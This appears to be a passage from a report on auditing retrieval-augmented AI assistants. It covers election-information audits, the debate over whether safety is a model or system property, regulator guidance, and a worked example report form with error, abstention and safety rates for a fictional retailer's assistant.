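An auditor would also need to know whether Claude searched. Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 midterm prompts and found that they searched the web on 92% and 95% of them. If the lower rate applied to the voting test, 8% of answers would have come without a search. Even if all of those were wrong, they would explain at most 8 of Claude's roughly 33 points, and the rest would involve poor search results or poor use of them. But the rate may not apply, because a tester using an API usually decides whether the model can search at all. A test with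 search switched off could produce many outdated answers that users of the website would never see.

The citations revealed a change that might not have been visible in the answers alone. Over the whole test, social media supplied 6% of citations and campaign websites 4.6%, but in October campaign sites appeared about two and a half times as often as social media. The products had evidently changed, mid-campaign, which sources they retrieved or cited, so a rise in accuracy that month would not have shown that the models had become more careful.

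### What each audit could observe

| Audit | Evidence about retrieval | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 and 2025 | Links in some answers | The ten products repeated more of the second month's false claims |
| NPR, July 2026 | Links from chatbots and search engines | On 30 questions, chatbots failed less often than search results |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | Answers before and after an article, some citing it | Certain models made particular errors through their APIs |
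| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | A large record of citations over time | Products differed in accuracy on common voting questions |

None of the four published a comparison of the same product with search on and off. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* comes closer. It describes tests of commercial models with web search and with a curated collection of evidence, and recommends curated evidence as the most promising approach for automated fact-checking. Most of the claims the models checked predated the tests, so it gives little guidance on breaking news, where the quality of search results matters most.

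### A procedure for live products

Before collecting answers, the auditor should write down the claim the audit is meant to support and finalize the questions and scoring rules. If the claim is about what ordinary users see, the main test should use the consumer website or app. The auditor can also run a sample of the same questions through the API at the same time.

Where the product allows it, an auditor can ask each question with search on and with search off, in random order and within a few hours. For example, an assistant might repeat 10% of false claims, decline 60% and debunk 30% with search off, then repeat 30% and debunk 70% with search on. Search would then have raised false answers by 20 percentage points and correct ones by 40, for those questions on that day. Supporting NewsGuard's explanation requires this kind of evidence. The switch may also change the assistant's hidden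 instructions, so the comparison measures the effect of the product's search feature as a whole. If there is no switch, the auditor can record which answers display a search, but those questions may differ from the ones the model answered from memory.

Auditors should save the full text of every answer, its links in order and any search queries the product displays. They should also record the date and time, place, language, interface, subscription tier and, if shown, the model name. Each test should use a new account with no history or saved memory. NewsGuard lists most of these factors as reasons results differ, and Hsu reports on the same problem with election answers in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Language made a large difference in the midterm test, where 32% of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with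 14% of the same questions in English.

Auditors can repeat each question several times on the same day, then again on later days. Differences within a day come mostly from randomness in the model and its search. Larger differences between days suggest that the product or the web has changed. Including a few questions with stable, well-documented answers helps distinguish product changes from web changes, because a shift in those answers points to the product. Daily repetition is feasible at scale. In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected over 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025).

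An auditor should archive the linked pages on the day of the test, since a publisher may correct or delete them. A rater can then judge whether the pages were true and sufficient to answer the question, without seeing the product's answer. The auditor can also later give the same pages and instruction to an old and a new model through an API. Any difference between their answers then can't come from newly published fact checks or a better retriever. The archived pages may not match the passages that the product's model originally received, so this comparison is evidence about how the models handle those pages, but it doesn't reconstruct the product.

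Auditors should keep some questions private for the next audit. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google updated some of its responses. That helps users who ask those exact questions, but a second audit with the same list could report a large improvement that doesn't extend to new questions.

An audit's published claim should name the product, interface, dates and type of question. NPR's test supports the claim that six chatbots debunked about three quarters of 15 foreign propaganda narratives in English in mid-July 2026. It does not support the broader claim that chatbots resist propaganda, which would also cover other languages, hostile prompts and next year's search engines. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring, which would show when a result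 like this has gone out of date.

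## Testing and reporting the whole system

An outside auditor has to test the whole product because the developer controls access to its separate parts. A developer, or a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model, can test either the model alone or the whole system. Testing the model alone is cheaper, and the result can be reused for every product built on that model, whereas a whole-system test has to be repeated when a part changes.

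### Why a model's score is not enough

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model can't be answered without specifying the context in which people will use it. They give the example of a phishing email, which may look like an ordinary request to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

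This argument doesn't establish that retrieval matters. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They also exclude overreliance on wrong legal or medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study models. Their example is an investigation that found high error rates when models answered election questions. But the system can matter even in such cases, as Proof News found when it compared consumer chatbots with their APIs.

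The simplest reason to test an assistant together with its retriever is that people use the whole system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when safeguards flagged a prompt meant for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it, while the API returned a refusal. Some evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had written an answer.

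The argument requires that retrieval changes behaviour, which the experiments on honesty and refusal have already established. It also requires that a model's score alone doesn't reliably predict the system's score, and this premise is the most open to dispute. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, Phi was the safest of five models both with and without documents, and Llama came second. A company free to choose any of the five could have picked the safest from closed-book scores. But a company that couldn't use Phi or Llama would have picked Qwen from those scores, because it ranked third without documents, even though it was the least safe with oracle or on-topic documents.

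Claims about what users will get therefore need to be based on tests of the system they will use. Tests of the model alone can still help a company draw up a shortlist.

### Whether safety is ever a property of the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that developers should make some safety interventions in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they don't consider model alignment useless and think developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

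Cullen's point is also about where to make a repair, which is separate from where to measure the result. A developer can retrain the model to improve refusals and still need to test the whole system to find out whether the improvement reaches users.

The more the rest of the system restricts the model, the less an assistant's safety depends on the model's behaviour. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The engineer has made that system safe regardless of how the model works. A customer service assistant writes free text, so its safety depends far more on the model's behaviour.

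*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions. Safety engineers work on downstream safety, which means they assess a system where people use it. They would test a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. Work on large language models usually concerns upstream safety, such as whether a model will explain how to make bombs, whatever the application. Retrieval blurs this division. Harmful instructions are an upstream concern, but the refusal experiments show that how often a model gives them can depend on the choice of corpus, which is made downstream.

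The earlier test for a disposition can help an evaluator decide whether to report a particular behaviour for the model or for each system. If a model's rate of bluffing triples when the evaluator changes the retriever or the instructions, the evaluator should report that rate for each system.

### Objections to testing whole systems

One objection is that there are too many systems. Four models, five retrievers, three corpora and four sets of instructions make 240 combinations. A company that deploys one assistant needs to test only one of them, perhaps with a few alternatives. But a company that sells a model to thousands of customers can't test all their systems or foresee what those customers will put in their corpora.

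The model's developer can instead publish scores for several kinds of supplied documents, such as oracle, on-topic and false ones. Each customer then measures how often its own retriever produces each kind. If π is the share of questions with context of kind c, and w the model's wrong-answer rate with that kind, the customer can estimate

$$P(\text{wrong})=\sum_c \pi_c\,w_c$$

This extends the earlier mixture formula to more than two kinds of context. It has the same weakness, since the error rates may differ with the customer's documents and instructions. It gives a first estimate, which the customer should check with a smaller test of the finished system. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about OpenAI's own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

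A single score for the system doesn't show what to repair, which is a reason to test the components as well. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends testing both. Testers first check the application's output as a whole. They then test components in isolation, or remove one and measure how the output changes. IMDA recommends component tests even when the output looks satisfactory, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

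When the corpus changes, an overall score goes out of date, but some of the measurements behind it last longer. If a retailer rewrites its returns policy, for example, the model's ability to read a correct page probably hasn't changed, so the retailer may need to recheck only how often the retriever finds the right page. It can limit the retest this way only if the original report gave the retrieval measurements separately.

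### Who needs to know which part is responsible

A customer choosing between two finished products can mostly judge each one as a whole, without working out which part caused a result, as the earlier example of models A and B showed.

A developer choosing a model for a new system needs to know how much of a result comes from the model, because the developer will replace the retriever and corpus. So does a researcher who claims that a training method makes models more honest. Suppose a company releases a model trained to admit ignorance and introduces a new search index at the same time. Wrong answers fall from 12% to 7%. If the old model gives wrong answers 8% of the time with the new index, the training accounts for only one of the five points, at least with that index. Testing the new model with the old index would show how much the training helps there.

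Regulators need to know which part of a system caused an error before they can assign duties. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people treat safety as a property of models partly because it would make accountability simple, with companies liable only when a model's safety guarantees failed. When a retailer's assistant uses retrieval, a wrong answer about a refund could come from an outdated page, which the retailer can correct, or from a model that made up a policy when it had no page. The retailer could reduce the second kind of error with better instructions, but the model's developer is better placed to reduce it for everyone.

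The EU's AI Act divides duties along similar lines. It treats a general-purpose model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Model providers generally have to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. System providers have separate duties that depend on the system's purpose. A retailer that adds a search tool to a model it bought and offers the result under its own name would usually be the provider of that system. If the assistant misinforms customers, the retailer would need the kind of evidence described here to show whether the model performed as documented.

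### What official guidance covers

Several public bodies have moved from testing models towards testing applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described its ARIA pilot as widening the object of study from the model to "the combined system of models and people" (NIST, 2024). ARIA evaluates applications, which NIST (2025) defines as AI-based systems that NIST can test through an API. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that matched 17 organizations deploying AI applications with 16 testing firms. The foundation explains in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that it did this because much existing work tests the safety of foundation models rather than the reliability of complete applications.

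Newer US guidance covers both approaches. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting the results of automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a second draft, which sets out a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's own goals. Both drafts are voluntary.

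In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published joint guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that tests reflect the conditions of real use, that evaluators measure the parts of a skill separately so that one part doesn't confound another, and that they record the model version, the provider and all settings. But the guidance is largely about capabilities. It leaves out tests of refusal, tool use and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so anyone evaluating a searching assistant's honesty or safety will need other sources for much of the method.

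According to the same guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold in real use. A developer that tested a model only without retrieved documents would find this hard to demonstrate for customers who use it with retrieval.

IMDA gives the most specific advice on retrieval. It compares the model to a student in an open-book exam, who may fail by finding the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. It advises testers to log what the retriever returned for each question, compare that with what it should have returned, and separately check whether the documents support the answer.

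IMDA's tip to prioritize recall needs more caution. IMDA reasons that models tend to be good at separating relevant from irrelevant information, but adds that a system with high recall and low accuracy may be giving the model too much irrelevant text. Retrieving more text also poses a risk to honesty. In the Minecraft experiments described earlier, models given ten passages instead of five were less likely to abstain when they should have. A team that tunes its retriever for recall should therefore check abstention as well as accuracy.

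### What developers report

Developers' published scores often come from different conditions. *Honesty &amp; Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests, all without web search or other tools. OpenAI's 2025 chart of errors in ChatGPT answers has browsing enabled:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
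|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because a model can make fewer errors simply by saying less. The thinking model made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3, so saying less explains little of its lower error rate. But these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better search queries, better reading of the results or greater willingness to admit ignorance. A developer would have to report results on the same questions with browsing on, with browsing off, and with every model given the same saved documents to separate these causes.

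A model's name may not identify what the evaluator tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT switched to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August while the coding tool Codex kept the July version. Two evaluators could both have reported scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month after testing different versions. Conversely, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have different names and safeguards but share an underlying model.

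### A report form

A useful report lets another evaluator repeat the test and work out which results still apply after the system changes. This example uses a fictional furniture retailer's assistant, which answers customers' questions about delivery, returns and warranties.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 3 November 2026, the assistant gave wrong answers to about 10% of a sample of customers' questions (95% interval: 8% to 13%) |
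| Model | Model M, version of 14 September, low reasoning effort, through the developer's API |
| Instructions and filters | Instructions v12, which limit answers to the help pages; input filter v3 |
| Retriever | BM25 and embeddings, merged and reranked; five passages; one search with the customer's own words |
| Corpus | 1,840 help pages, saved on 2 November |
| Questions | 600 in English, drawn at random from October's logs; none used to tune the system |
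| Judge | An LLM judge that agreed with staff on 190 of 200 answers |
| Retrieval | Sufficient and true for 82% of questions, sufficient but outdated for 3%, insufficient for 15%; labelled by staff |

The claim names a date and a population of questions because the result may not hold at other times or for other questions. Keeping the 600 questions out of tuning also matters. If the retailer had adjusted the passage length until the assistant did well on these questions, the score would overstate how well it handles new ones.

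The next part of the report gives the scores by document condition. For the last three rows, the evaluator supplied the documents and used a separate set of 200 questions, but kept the same model and instructions.

| Documents | Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved: sufficient and true | 492 | 458 | 14 | 20 (4%) |
| Retrieved: sufficient but outdated | 18 | 1 | 2 | 15 (83%) |
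| Retrieved: insufficient | 90 | 9 | 54 | 27 (30%) |
| All retrieved | 600 | 468 | 70 | 62 (10%) |
| Supplied: oracle | 200 | 186 | 6 | 8 (4%) |
| Supplied: outdated | 200 | 10 | 30 | 160 (80%) |
| Supplied: on-topic | 200 | 16 | 120 | 64 (32%) |

The retailer can use the rows to decide what to fix, which it couldn't do from the overall error rate of 10% alone. Outdated pages caused about a quarter of the wrong answers (15 of 62) despite affecting only 3% of questions. If staff corrected those pages and the model answered from them as accurately as it does from other correct pages, the error rate would fall from 10.3% to about 8%. The retailer could reduce the 27 wrong answers with insufficient context by using a better retriever, or a model or instructions that lead to more abstention.

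The supplied documents provide a check on the method. Combining their error rates with the retrieval measurements gives

$$0.82\times 4\%+0.03\times 80\%+0.15\times 32\%\approx 10.5\%$$

which is close to the observed 10.3%. A large gap would suggest that the supplied documents didn't resemble what the retriever returns, or that the two sets of questions differed in difficulty.

The report should also give the range of error rates across retrievers. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 14.5% of the 600 questions with BM25 alone, 12% with embeddings alone and 10.3% with the deployed combination. A developer considering Model M for another system could see that its error rate depends noticeably on the retriever, even with the same corpus and questions. Because these three retrievers are related, others could give error rates outside this range.

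The evaluator should report safety results separately. Suppose the evaluator sends the assistant 200 requests for help with refund fraud, and the corpus includes a page warning staff about common tricks. The retriever returns this page for 12 requests. The assistant gives usable advice for five of those and for two of the other 188, so the total unsafe rate is 3.5%. Removing the page might reduce the rate to about 1%, although those 12 requests may have been harder to refuse for other reasons. The evaluator should also report over-refusals. In this example, three of the 70 abstentions on ordinary questions were refusals on safety grounds.

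A test of this size will often miss rare failures. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 1,000 questions, a sample of 600 has a 55% chance of containing none. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but this is too low. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. A report that found no failures should therefore state how common a failure could be without the test revealing it.

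### When to test again

IMDA recommends retesting on a schedule, after user feedback that reveals gaps, and after significant changes to the application, such as a new model or new instructions. It covers document updates mainly through scheduled reviews, which should be more frequent where information changes quickly. For an assistant with retrieval, retesting after each document update is safer, because a new returns policy, for example, can make answers wrong the same day.

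| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, its version or its reasoning setting | All answers; retrieval measurements too if the model writes the queries |
| Instructions or filters | All answers; retrieval measurements too if the change affects queries |
| Retriever, passage length or number of passages | Retrieval measurements and answers with retrieved documents |
| A few pages in the corpus | Both, for questions on the affected subjects |
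| Much of the corpus | Retrieval measurements and answers with retrieved documents |
| New subjects, languages or kinds of user | The full test, with new questions |
| Judge | Grading of the saved answers |
| No known change | A fixed set of questions every month |

The monthly check is meant to catch unannounced changes, such as a model update behind an unchanged name. The retailer should also relabel the retrieved documents for a sample of recent questions, since customers may start asking about things the help pages don't cover. If the share of questions with insufficient context rose from 15% to 25% and outdated pages stayed at 3%, the conditional rates in the report would predict an error rate of about 13%, which would be a reason to run the full test early.

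For routine reviews, IMDA suggests a quick check with a small, targeted subset of the original questions. A small subset can detect only large changes. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 50 questions per test would reliably detect a rise in wrong answers from 10% to about a third, but detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200. Repeating the same questions reduces the number needed somewhat, but the retailer should add new ones each time, because staff may have corrected only the pages that the old questions showed to be wrong.
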